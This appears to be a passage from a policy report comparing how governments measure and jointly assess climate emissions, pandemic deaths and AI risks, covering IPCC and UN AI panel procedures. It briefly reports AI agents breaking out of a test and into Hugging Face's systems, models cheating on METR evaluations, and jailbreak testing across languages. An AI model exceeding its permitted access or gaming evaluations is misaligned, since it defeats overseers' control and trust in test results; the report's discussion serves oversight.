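Sixteen years after Copenhagen, the United States itself stopped reporting. For the first time in nearly 30 years, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not publish the national inventory, which was due in April 2025, according to CBS News' *The EPA didn't release its annual U.S. greenhouse gas emissions report*. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained the inventory through a freedom of information request and published it. Later that year the EPA proposed to end a programme under which thousands of power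 plants, refineries and other sites report their emissions, according to Grist's *Trump axes climate reporting program, ignoring international courts and frontline communities*. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement.

The United Nations Environment Programme still produced a figure, estimating in October 2026 that American emissions had risen by 133 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. This was 70% of the growth among all the countries whose emissions rose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). KJZZ's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026) notes that the report included a statement that the American government "does not endorse or agree with its analysis or conclusions". The government had sent no comments on the analysis, so readers cannot tell which part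 it disputes.

### The gap in China's coal figures

Outsiders can sometimes check a secretive state's data by comparing two of its own publications. China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes energy figures for the whole country and for each province, and the provincial figures should add up to the national total. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, calculated carbon dioxide emissions from both sets. For 2010 they got 7,693 million tonnes from the national figures and 9,084 million from the provincial ones, a difference about as large as Japan's annual emissions.

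The bureau attributed the discrepancy to the use of different factors for converting each fuel into a standard unit of energy. Guan and colleagues pointed out that the physical tonnes of coal should then have matched, but the provinces together reported burning 3,910 million tonnes of raw coal in 2010, while the national figure was 3,163 million. Most of the gap came from manufacturing and from coal washing, a cleaning process often done by small firms with poor records.

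Political incentives probably widened the gap by pushing the provincial total up and the national total down. Local officials' careers depended on economic growth, so they tended to overstate output and then had to report enough energy use to match it. The national government had promised to use energy more efficiently, which gave it a reason to prefer low figures. The researchers did not claim that either total was right. Provincial and national figures for steel and cement differed by only about 2% or 3%, so Chinese statisticians could evidently count some things consistently.

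Part of the answer came in 2015, when China revised its past coal consumption upwards, by as much as 17% for some years. ENN's *China's carbon emissions may be lower than estimated* reports that a study published the same year, with Guan among its authors, put China's energy use in 2000–2012 at 10% above the national statistics. But the study also found that Chinese coal released on average 40% less carbon per tonne than the IPCC's default factors implied, because much of it was of poor quality. Foreign estimates that relied on those defaults had therefore been too high, even though China had been understating how much coal it burned. Finding the error in the default factors required samples of Chinese coal, so nobody could have done it from abroad.

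The government has acknowledged that its data need improvement. In an official plan quoted in the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Uncertainties in Emissions Estimates*, it promised a better and more uniform carbon accounting system by 2025.

### Measuring from outside the country

Satellites are more useful for measuring methane emissions than carbon dioxide emissions. The air already contains so much carbon dioxide that even a large power station usually raises the concentration a satellite measures by less than 1%. Researchers have estimated the emissions of individual power stations from satellite data, but a national total still depends mainly on fuel statistics. The air contains much less methane, so a big leak stands out. In 2022 the International Energy Agency, drawing partly on satellite data, estimated that the energy industry's methane emissions were about 70% higher than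 governments had reported.

The best example of measurement without a country's permission is the tracking of CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas once common in insulating foam. Countries had agreed to stop making it by 2010, and they reported that they had. In 2018, American scientists found that global emissions were rising again. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used air samples from South Korea and Japan, with computer models of the wind, to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. By then, Chinese authorities had begun raiding illegal factories, and emissions soon fell.

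Scientists could detect the illegal production without Chinese consent because the wind carried the evidence across the border. Production should also have been close to zero, so they did not have to separate illegal production from a large legal trade. Neither advantage applies to dangerous AI models. Satellite photographs can show how big a data centre is and roughly how much cooling it needs, but not whether its computers are training a model that can design weapons or recommending videos.

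### Counting the dead in India and China

The COVID-19 pandemic produced two serious disputes about deaths, which seem like the easiest thing for governments to agree on. India's dispute was over the WHO's estimate of *excess deaths*, meaning deaths from all causes minus the number expected without the pandemic. On 5 May 2022, the WHO published an estimate of 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide for 2020 and 2021, including 4.7 million in India. India's official count of COVID-19 deaths for those two years was about 481,000.

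The two numbers measure different things, since excess deaths include people who died because hospitals were full. Even so, the ratio of nearly ten to one was hard to explain without a large undercount. The WHO lacked complete monthly figures from the Indian government, so its researchers estimated the national total from deaths registered in 17 states and territories, including some data that journalists had obtained. India's health ministry objected to these sources and argued that a model suitable for a small country like Tunisia might not work for one of 1.3 billion people.

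Two days before the WHO published its estimate, India released its own registration data for 2020, which showed about 475,000 more deaths than in 2019. The ministry treated this as evidence against the WHO. But India's worst wave came in the spring of 2021, and the government did not publish that year's registrations until May 2025, three years after the dispute. They showed 10.2 million deaths, about 2.1 million more than in 2020. Better registration may account for part of the rise. The increase was still more than four times India's official COVID-19 count for 2020 and 2021 combined, though less than half the WHO's estimate.

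The dispute over China's COVID-19 deaths was about how to define them. After China dropped most of its pandemic controls on 7 December 2022, the virus spread through a population with little immunity. Officials announced that they would count only deaths from pneumonia or respiratory failure caused by the virus. This excluded people with heart disease who caught COVID-19 and died of a heart attack, though many other countries would have counted them. The official death count rose by fewer than 40 in the first month of the wave.

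On 4 January 2023, Michael Ryan, the WHO's head of emergencies, called China's definition of a COVID-19 death too narrow. It counted only deaths from respiratory failure. Ten days later, China announced 59,938 hospital deaths between 8 December and 12 January, of which 5,503 were from respiratory failure and 54,435 were of people who had the virus along with another disease. Including the second group made the hospital count about eleven times larger. The new total still excluded deaths at home.

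Outsiders had to use indirect evidence for the rest. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) combined counts of staff obituaries at three Chinese universities with data on internet searches for words such as "crematorium". They estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January, with a range from 0.7 to 4.4 million. In July 2023, Zhejiang province published and then removed a figure showing about 70% more cremations in the first quarter than a year earlier.

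The Chinese dispute was in one way easier to handle than the Indian one, because once officials published the two groups of hospital deaths separately, readers could apply the definition they preferred. The WHO could not settle its argument with India this way, because the missing figures were in government offices. An AI incident count would run into both disputed definitions and missing government data. Governments could reduce disputes over definitions by publishing incidents by type, so that people in other countries can add up the types they care about.

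### Health readiness scores

The International Health Regulations require every state to report health emergencies and also to submit yearly scores of its own readiness for an epidemic. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, many specialists no longer trusted self-assessment alone. In 2016 the WHO introduced the *Joint External Evaluation*. If a government invites them, foreign specialists spend about a week with its officials and agree scores with them on a five-point scale. Feng-Jen Tsai and Rebecca Katz (2018) compared the two kinds of score and found that governments tended to rate themselves higher than the external teams did.

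Two American organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on 140 questions. They used only public information, so they did not need an invitation from the countries they scored. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while New Zealand came 35th and Vietnam 50th. Within a year, New Zealand and Vietnam had kept Covid-19 deaths extremely low, while the United States and the United Kingdom had some of the worst death rates in the rich world.

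A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found that neither this index nor the official readiness scores helped to explain infection rates, but trust did. Countries where people trusted the government and each other tended to have fewer infections.

Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) defended the index, arguing that well-prepared countries also count their dead more completely and have older populations. After they adjusted for both, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. This is a good reason not to dismiss the index, but it doesn't justify which countries ranked highest. The scores were based mostly on whether a country had laboratories, plans and laws, which could not show whether its leaders would follow the plans or its people would cooperate.

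### Why AI evidence comes from developers

The company that trains a model has access to it weeks or months before anyone else. It also holds the training data, the test records and the logs of what users ask. Some of the most important tests, such as those on biological weapons, would be dangerous to publish in full. The World Internet Conference concedes that companies have the most direct knowledge of their models, but says outsiders cannot easily tell from corporate statements whether safeguards are fully in place.

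Law has not done much to change this. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods. Two companies could both comply and publish results that nobody can compare. A company also has a financial interest in its results, since a worrying one may delay a product. Its evidence is most believable when it embarrasses the company, as when a developer reports that its own agents broke out of a test. Sometimes another organization also has records of what happened. When agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face could examine its own systems.

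Outsiders can check much more about a model if the developer publishes its *weights*, the numbers produced in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on the developer's computers and outsiders send it questions.

| What an outsider may want to know | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| How it answers dangerous questions | Yes, if the developer allows the test | Yes |
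| Whether a second team gets the same result from the same model | Only while the developer keeps that version running | Yes, since the file does not change |
| What it can do once its refusals are removed | Only with the developer's help | Yes, by retraining it |
| What it learned from | No | Usually no |
| How people are using it | Only from the developer's logs | Mostly unknown, even to the developer |

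Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a proper audit requires more than asking a model questions and reading its answers. An auditor with the weights can look for the internal patterns behind a bad answer and can train the model further to bring out abilities that don't normally appear. Without that access, an auditor may mistake a well-behaved model for a harmless one. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol independently, but when METR's results proved unreliable, it relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores.

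Openness helps people check a model more than it helps them control its use. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or see what they do with it, whereas the operator of a closed service can block a criminal's account. A government can therefore know a great deal about an open model's dangers and still be unable to do much about them.

When the American testing centre CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it did not need DeepSeek's cooperation. A Chinese institute could not do the same with a closed American model, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in China. This partly supports Liu Chong's complaint about closed models, whatever other reasons CICIR had for making it.

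### Joint tests by the AI institutes

The international network of government AI institutes has made the most progress in getting several countries to test the same model. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls the network one of the most tangible results of the global AI summits. Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, complains that officials now make AI policy with few verified measurements, and compares this to regulating road safety without crash tests.

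The network ran three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, a trial run mainly to find out whether institutes could use the same procedure. It tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts that were not in a text it had been given.

In the second joint test, in early 2025, Singapore led teams from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. More than 6,000 translated prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaks*, which are tricks to get around a model's refusals.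 The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

The teams had an AI model judge every answer and had people review the answers too, and the two did not always agree. The AI judge's reliability also varied by language. Some answers are hard to mark because the model first refuses the request and then provides what the user wanted. A hurried marker may notice only the refusal and pass the answer.

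The same nine participants carried out the third exercise, on AI agents. Using both open and closed models, they tested whether agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. The organisers said they were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores. Seemingly minor settings, such as how many attempts an agent gets, could change the result.

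These exercises provide limited evidence of how closely two institutes' results would agree. The teams largely divided the languages between them, so a low score in Telugu could reflect the model, the translation or the people marking it. To separate these, two institutes would have to run the same test in the same language without seeing each other's results. The United States helped to lead the first exercise, but neither it nor China was among the participants listed for the other two. The network has usefully shown that friendly governments can learn to test together, but joint testing between rival governments is harder and remains untried.

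### A readiness assessment for AI

The World Internet Conference has produced an AI index similar to the Global Health Security Index. It assessed how ready 24 countries, including the United States and China, were at the end of August 2026 to govern frontier AI. Working from public information, researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used the answers to place it in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

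Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries reached those tiers for incident reporting (6), controls on how companies deploy AI (5), or the governance of data, supply chains and open-source models (5). The same was true of several other indicators, including cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7). By contrast, 16 countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, and 16 had them for monitoring risks.

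The scoring rules affect these numbers. To reach the second tier for incident reporting, a country needs an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and at least one public record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling an AI incident. A government that handles incidents well but publishes no record of them would not qualify. The second tier for deployment controls requires that a regulator has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system, so a country whose companies have given it no cause to do so could not qualify.

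A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence, as the World Internet Conference acknowledges. This favours countries that publish a lot. EU laws are counted separately for France, Germany and Italy, so a single EU decision can change the results for three of the 24 countries.

The assessment avoids one mistake of the health index by giving no country an overall score or rank. However, it shares the index's bigger weakness, which is that it depends largely on documents and official announcements. The 2020 pandemic tested the health index, but no AI emergency has yet tested whether countries with a reporting channel respond better than countries without one. The results are best read as a list of what governments have made public. That list is still useful because diplomats can ask about each gap without accusing anyone.

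### Using a figure that only one side can produce

Scientists normally trust a measurement more when someone else can repeat it. No foreign government can repeat China's count of its coal, but climate negotiators still use Chinese inventories every year because other evidence limits how wrong the figures can be. Coal leaves traces in trade records, provincial statistics and steel output, so a government that wanted to hide a lot of it would have to falsify many records consistently.

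How accurate a figure has to be depends on how it is used. In 2009 China promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. If it reported a 40% cut but true emissions in 2020 were 18% higher than reported, the size of the gap in 2010, the real cut would be only about 29%, assuming the 2005 figure was correct. If the 2005 figure was too low by the same proportion, the real cut would be exactly 40%. A consistent error doesn't distort a trend, but Guan and colleagues found that the Chinese gap fell from 10% in 2003 to 5% in 2004 and then grew to 18% in 2010.

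AI measurements currently fail this test by a wide margin. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending only on how METR treated cheating. A rival government that saw only a reported time horizon would also not know how many attempts the model had, or whether the company had tested the version it planned to release. Outsiders can roughly check emissions against fuel records, but they have no comparable way to check what a closed model can do.

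Such figures are good enough for some purposes. A country acting in parallel can learn from a foreign test result even if it might be off by 20%. It can also take a warning seriously without repeating the test, since a government has little reason to invent a danger in its own company's product. But if one country has agreed to stop training as long as the other's models stay below some score, a figure that only the other side can produce is almost useless, because the other side gains by reporting a low one.

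Open-weight models partly solve this problem. American and Chinese testers could each download the same Chinese model, run the same test on it separately and exchange the results. If one side found a success rate of 40% and the other 42%, each would have reason to trust the other's procedure. If the results were 40% and 70%, the gap would not have to mean that either government had lied, and the testers could look for its cause without exposing secrets. Laboratories do much the same when they measure a shared reference sample before comparing their own data.

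That would check the testers' methods, but not whether they report honestly on closed models. For those, the World Internet Conference suggests exploring *hardware attestation*, in which a chip produces a signed record of the software it is running, and audits that answer an agreed question without revealing the model. Both would have to work on computers that the other side owns and might tamper with. A third country could instead test both sides' closed models, but the companies would have to give it access, and the two governments would have to agree on which country to trust.

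American officials can currently download many of the best Chinese models and repeat measurements on them as often as they like, while Chinese officials have to rely on American companies for much of what they know about the leading American models. The American advantage would shrink if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, which they could do at any time.

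## How governments and scientists agree on one assessment

Governments that trust each other's test results still have to decide what those results mean. An assessment requires people to weigh, for example, an alarming laboratory test against the small number of real accidents, and to say how confident they are in their conclusion. A government that dislikes the conclusion can attack either the science or the people who weighed the evidence.

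David Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, asked why officials use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. Drawing on cases such as El Niño forecasts and farm research, they concluded that advice must be all of the following: *credible*, meaning that the evidence and reasoning are sound; relevant to a decision that somebody faces; and *legitimate*, meaning that people with different values and interests believe the process treated them fairly. If a group of American scientists wrote an accurate and useful report on the dangers of Chinese models, the Chinese government would probably still ignore it, because no Chinese scientist had a say in it.

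Cash and colleagues found that improving one quality of an assessment often damages another. For example, officials who help write a report are more likely to accept it, but outsiders may suspect them of softening it. All the bodies described below have faced this trade-off.

### How the IPCC approves a summary

In the IPCC, governments control the questions and the summary, and scientists control the evidence. Experts first propose an outline for an assessment, and governments approve it. Governments and other organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), the bureau considers expertise and the balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines.

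The authors assess published research and write a first draft, which outside experts review. Experts and governments then review a second draft together, and the authors must answer every comment in writing. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors cited about 14,000 papers and answered more than 78,000 comments. The authors settle disagreements by discussion, without voting. Bommasani explains that when they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms or set out the competing interpretations.

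Governments then meet for a week or more to approve the summary for policymakers. The chair puts each sentence on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the meeting moves on when nobody objects. The authors attend and can refuse any wording that the full report does not support. Governments accept the full report, which can run to thousands of pages, without editing it line by line.

In principle, a government can remove a true sentence from the summary but cannot insert a false one. When the IPCC met in Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the conclusion that people were changing the climate. The draft described an "appreciable" human influence. After a long argument, the delegates kept the finding but weakened the word to "discernible".

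The procedure gives governments a good reason to stand by the result, since they have agreed to every line. It also favours delegations that can afford to stay until the end. The March 2023 session in Interlaken, Switzerland, ended two days late, after some delegates from poorer countries had gone home.

### The figures that disappeared in Berlin

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of an IPCC report on reducing emissions. The draft contained figures that sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. Emissions from upper-middle-income countries, which included China and Brazil, had grown quickly, and by 2010 they were about as large as those of high-income countries. Several developing countries objected to the grouping. The IPCC works by consensus, so the figures and the accompanying text were removed.

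The objectors were thinking about the next climate treaty, since negotiators were due to agree on new commitments in Paris in 2015. The 1992 convention had given extra duties to the countries that were rich at the time, but not to China or Brazil. A figure with four groups of countries would have carried the IPCC's authority and made the convention's division into two look out of date.

Some of the deleted material would have helped poorer countries. The median high-income country emitted about 13 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person in 2010, roughly nine times as much as the median low-income country. There was also a reasonable technical objection to the grouping, because it classified countries by recent income even for earlier decades. Some countries were in the upper-middle group partly because their economies had boomed, so the group's emissions tended to show a steep rise.

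Three groups of IPCC scientists interpreted the episode in *Science* that July. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi thought policymakers had lost information they needed. In their view, the old division between developed and developing countries hid too much, and researchers should seriously study better ways to group countries.

Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha argued that any way of presenting emissions data has political implications, and that authors should expect governments to notice them. They doubted that politicians had simply censored science in Berlin. On this reading, the delegates there had raised a fair question about the categories, even if they did so to protect their own interests.

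Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the report's co-chairs, and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. Mapmakers cannot keep values out of a map entirely, but they can show several routes and where each leads. They also noted that the missing figures were still in the full report and its technical summary, which governments had accepted.

Dubash and colleagues were right that the grouping was open to challenge, so "censorship" is too strong a word. But deleting the figures was a poor remedy. It left readers of the summary with less information and no sign that anyone had disagreed, and few ministers look them up in the technical summary. The summary could have shown the same emissions by income group, by region and per person, so that readers could see how much the grouping mattered.

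Besides removing the income figures, governments cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins of Harvard, who helped to lead the chapter on that subject. He complained about the cuts and suggested calling the document a summary *by* policymakers. Each deletion removed something that at least one government found uncomfortable.

An AI assessment could easily run into a similar dispute. Most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, so delegates would read a seemingly technical chart of risks from open and closed models as a comparison of the two countries.

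### Whether consensus hides the worst cases

Some researchers think the IPCC's method makes it too cautious even when governments don't change the text. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) called this *erring on the side of least drama*. They argued that scientists value restraint and fear a false alarm more than a false reassurance, so a large group of them tends to agree on a mild statement.

In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors could not agree on how to model it. The report stated this, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. The next assessment, in 2013, raised the top of the range to 98 centimetres.

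The IPCC has also overstated warming and its effects. Its first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing. The world has since warmed by about 0.2°C per decade, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than assumed. The 2007 assessment included a badly sourced claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and this error led to an outside review of the IPCC in 2010. The tendency that Brysse and colleagues found therefore seems to hold for some subjects, particularly ice sheets, but not in general.

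Governments and scientists can deal with much of the problem through better reporting while still working by consensus. In 2021 the IPCC gave its likely range for sea level rise and separately stated that, with very high emissions, it could not rule out a rise of nearly two metres by 2100. Scientists who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still agree that no one has ruled it out.

AI needs this kind of statement more than climate science does, because the worst outcomes have no historical record. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke about AI risks at an event in New York in September 2026. He separated what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", on which experts still disagree. He added that scientists who shout about the risks only invite others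 to shout back.

### The UN panel and the votes behind it

Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The UN General Assembly set up the panel without a vote on 26 August 2025, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Secretary-General António Guterres told the panel at its first meeting that it would help governments move "from competing claims to shared facts", according to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

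The agreement did not last. Euronews (2026) reports that Guterres proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. On 12 February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday notes that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

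According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN should return to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She did not object to any of the scientists, but Ukraine, which supported the panel, had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee because of his ties to a state-owned bank. This was evidently Andrei Neznamov, whom the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists as a managing director at Sberbank.

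Governments have much less control over the UN's AI panel than over the IPCC. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone wanted to keep the big technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States.

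The negotiators could not agree on how the panel should work, so they adopted a vague text and left the members to write their own rules. In the IPCC, by contrast, governments set the rules. Britain's delegate asked the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

The panel's members first met in March 2026 and released their preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. Speed makes the panel more relevant, since a six-year study of AI would describe systems no longer in use, but it leaves less time for review. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended a middle course, in which working groups would report on their subjects every six months and the annual report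 would build on their findings.

The panel can also publish short briefs between annual reports, though Oweke's article says these briefs get less scientific scrutiny. It released its first brief, about the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests, on 21 September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief as an "advance unedited version", timed for the week when world leaders were in New York. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, before governments meet in New York that May for their second dialogue on AI governance.

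The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI excludes military AI, so its report does not cover autonomous weapons or chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. The World Internet Conference's report also excludes military AI.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is older than the UN panel and began outside the UN. Governments commissioned it at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and the British government provides the secretariat. Bengio leads this report too. The 2025 edition had 96 expert contributors, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN, according to Bommasani.

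Those advisers are a mixed group. An early list in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* includes Canada's chief science adviser, a French civil servant who coordinated national AI policy and, for China, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They comment on drafts but have no power to approve the text, which the writers control. The interim edition, published in May 2024, included an objection from the Irish adviser, who thought its language made humanity's outlook seem too bleak.

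The writers may use research that has not been peer reviewed. They judge each source by its originality, its influence and how openly it describes its methods and limits. Much of the important evidence in this field first appears on company websites, so a stricter rule would leave them with very little to assess. Bommasani considers the report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but distinguishes synthesis from forming a consensus. The writers can record where scientists already agree, but they do not bring the whole field together to work out its disagreements.

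The 2026 edition came out on 3 February, backed by about 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Britain and the European Union. The United States had supported the previous edition but declined to back this one. Bengio told *Time* that American officials had commented on drafts. They gave no public reason for withholding support, so it is unclear whether they disliked the findings or the idea of an international report.

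| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | An elected bureau, from nominations | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints | The chair and the writing team; governments nominate advisers |
| Who pays | Governments, through a common fund | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Mainly the British government |
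| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The members | The writers |
| What happens to dissent | Authors describe it, and governments can have objections recorded | Members declare "broad consensus" | Writers decide; advisers comment |
| Time per report | Six or seven years for a full assessment | About a year; the first took three months | About a year |

The two AI bodies are less independent of each other than the table suggests. They share a chairman, and the UN panel's report cites the *International AI Safety Report*. If both reach the same conclusion, a sceptical government could fairly give their agreement less weight than agreement between two fully independent bodies.

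### What the Umeå researchers found missing

A week after the UN panel published its preliminary report, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in the magazine Tech Policy Press. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel asked readers to trust it without showing why they should, though they did not accuse anyone of corruption. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

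One concern was that the panel names its donors but not how much each gave or on what conditions. It has also published no declarations of its members' interests. The Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* says that members must disclose conflicts of interest, but outside readers can't check disclosures that aren't published. Tucker and colleagues also wanted a clearer separation between the panel and its secretariat, which is coordinated by a UN technology office with its own policy agenda. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted that office to have the job.

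They also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings. This worry looks weaker, because the preliminary report states that the panel had full discretion over the content and that the text does not represent the views of the UN or any government. Nothing in it suggests that governments approved it line by line, as they do at the IPCC.

Their complaint about disagreement is stronger. The panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but in its report it claims a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Readers cannot tell which points some members do not endorse. The report does list subjects on which the evidence is too thin for firm conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how far it helps non-state groups to make biological weapons. That list is useful, but it does not show where the members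 disagree or how many are on each side.

Tucker and colleagues point out another inconsistency. The panel warns that developers run many of the safety tests on their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rely on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". Tucker and colleagues count the doubling time of AI task lengths as such evidence. This is a little unfair to METR, which is not a developer, although it does depend on companies for early access to their models. The panel could hardly ignore such evidence, because little else exists for the newest systems, but it could state who produced each important figure and whether anyone outside the company had repeated the measurement.

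The panel does not seem to have replied to the Umeå group directly. Its September brief partly meets one of the group's recommendations by separating what the Hugging Face incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. Meanwhile, pressure over the panel's financial ties has grown. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

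The IPCC has also had trouble with conflicts of interest. Its authors disclose their interests confidentially to a committee, which in March 2026 found no conflicts among those writing the next assessment. The National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests* reports that in October a *Guardian* investigation found 20 cases that raised strong concerns. They included two employees of the Saudi state oil company who were among the 223 lead authors assessing how to cut emissions. The IPCC listed one of them under Imperial College London, where he has an honorary post.

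An oil company's engineers may know a lot about capturing carbon, just as a Google researcher knows a lot about AI. Excluding them all would leave an assessment with less expertise. But readers need to know who they work for, and the *Guardian*'s findings support the Umeå group's preference for publishing each member's interests rather than keeping them confidential, as the IPCC does.

### When a major power leaves

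In 2026 the United States left, or began to leave, the main institutions behind the shared baselines in climate and health. Trump had ordered the withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026 after the required year's notice. In the order, he blamed the WHO for mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and giving in to political pressure from member states, and complained that the United States paid far more than its share.

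On 7 January 2026, Trump directed his government to withdraw from 66 international organisations that he considered contrary to American interests, including the UNFCCC and the IPCC. Leaving the UNFCCC takes a year from formal notice, so the United States cannot be out before 2027. The IPCC requires no such notice, and a government leaves when it stops participating and paying. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the organisations as variously wasteful, badly run, captured by hostile interests or a threat to American sovereignty.

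These reasons concern money, fairness and power more than particular scientific findings. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the administration was mainly attacking legitimacy. But Trump had also told the UN in September 2025 that climate change was a "con job". A more careful procedure might have answered the complaint about sovereignty, though it probably would not have persuaded a president who rejects the conclusion.

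The scientific work has so far suffered less than the institutions. When the US administration kept its officials away from an IPCC meeting in China in February 2025, a group of American universities organised their own nominations, and American scientists are still writing chapters of the next assessment. California joined the WHO's outbreak response network the day after the US withdrawal from the WHO took effect. However, the WHO had to cut its planned 2026–27 budget by about a fifth, which leaves fewer people to collect and check health data from other countries.

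The greater loss is political, because an IPCC summary is useful in negotiations when every government taking part has approved it and none can easily dismiss it. Once the United States stops approving the summaries, its negotiators are free to dismiss them. The remaining governments may find it easier to agree on a text, but that text no longer commits the United States, which has the second-largest emissions.

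The same thing has happened early on with AI. The United States voted against the UN panel's members and did not back the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, while China supported both. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) presented the panel's work as a "shared evidence base". China can therefore cite these assessments as the world's view, which may make the United States trust them less.

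The US government's absence also matters more for AI than for climate, because American companies hold so much of the evidence. The UN panel's two American members cannot order a company to hand over its test results. If Washington dislikes a finding in the full report in 2027, American officials can answer that they never accepted the panel. They would find it harder to disown a joint finding from their own talks with China, but no other country would have a say in it.

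## Turning a measurement into an agreed trigger

Governments can accept the same assessment of a danger without having to act on it. A threshold requires them to act once a measurement passes a set level. For example, a mayor and a farmer can both read a gauge and agree that a river is 4.2 metres deep. But if the town decides that the mayor must open the floodgates above 4 metres, a farmer whose fields would flood has a reason to dispute the gauge, the figure and the place where the town measures.

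Agreeing on a metric lets people avoid disputes about values, but those disputes return as soon as somebody has to act on it. Lowering the threshold for action catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms. Measurement can't settle whether a missed danger or a false alarm is worse, because that depends on who is harmed by each.

### Four questions about an outbreak

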